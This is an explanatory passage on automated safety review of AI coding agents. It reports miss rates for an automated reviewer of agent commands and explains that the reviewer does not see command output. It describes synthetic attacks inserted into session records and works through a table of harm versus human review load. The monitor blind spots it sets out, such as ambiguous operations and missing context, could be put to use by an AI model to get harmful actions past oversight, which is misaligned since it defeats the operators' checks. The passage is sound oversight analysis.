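In the tester study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a tired reviewer after the automated check would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the comparison, and the commands were clearly dangerous. But in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous operations scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

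Auto mode also has less operational context than the agent it supervises. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output, so that a malicious web page or the agent's own arguments can't influence it. If the agent finds a freeze in the change calendar, the reviewing model doesn't receive that result, so the shop would have to write the freeze into the reviewing model's settings.

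More context seems to help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode, mainly by giving the reviewing model more information about the environment, and auto mode's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

That advice makes sense if there are few such changes. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many users who rejected a plan probably just wanted something different, but they had at least read it.

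### How many reviews prevent one harmful repair?

GuardedAct provides one of the few measured trade-offs between harm and human workload. Raising its rollback-confidence threshold sends more repairs to a person. Cai and colleagues report these results from their tests with injected faults:

| Threshold | Harm rate | Sent to a person | Recovered within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 5% | 94% |
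| 0.55 | below 4% | 28% | 90% |
| 0.70 | below 4% | 50% | 82% |
| 0.90 | below 2% | 80% | 65% |

The paper doesn't define the harm rate, but it can't be the same as collateral damage, which was 5.2% at a threshold of 0.6. If it is the share of incidents in which a repair did harm, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.55 adds 230 reviews per 1,000 incidents and prevents at least 80 harmful repairs, or fewer than three reviews for each one prevented. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.90 adds another 520 reviews and prevents fewer than 40 harmful repairs, or more than 13 reviews for each one prevented. This second increase also leaves 250 more incidents unresolved after five minutes.

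Thirteen reviews might still be worthwhile if they prevent an outage during a sale, but that depends on how attentive the reviewers are. The experiment didn't measure whether they became less careful as requests increased.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of an agent's 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. A duty manager who reviews all 1,000 and catches 5% of the harmful ones stops one. If a risk score flags only 50 actions for review, including 12 of the harmful ones, the manager can spend 20 times as long on each. Catching half of those 12 would stop six. The manager would wrongly approve the other six, and the eight harmful actions that weren't flagged would run without review.
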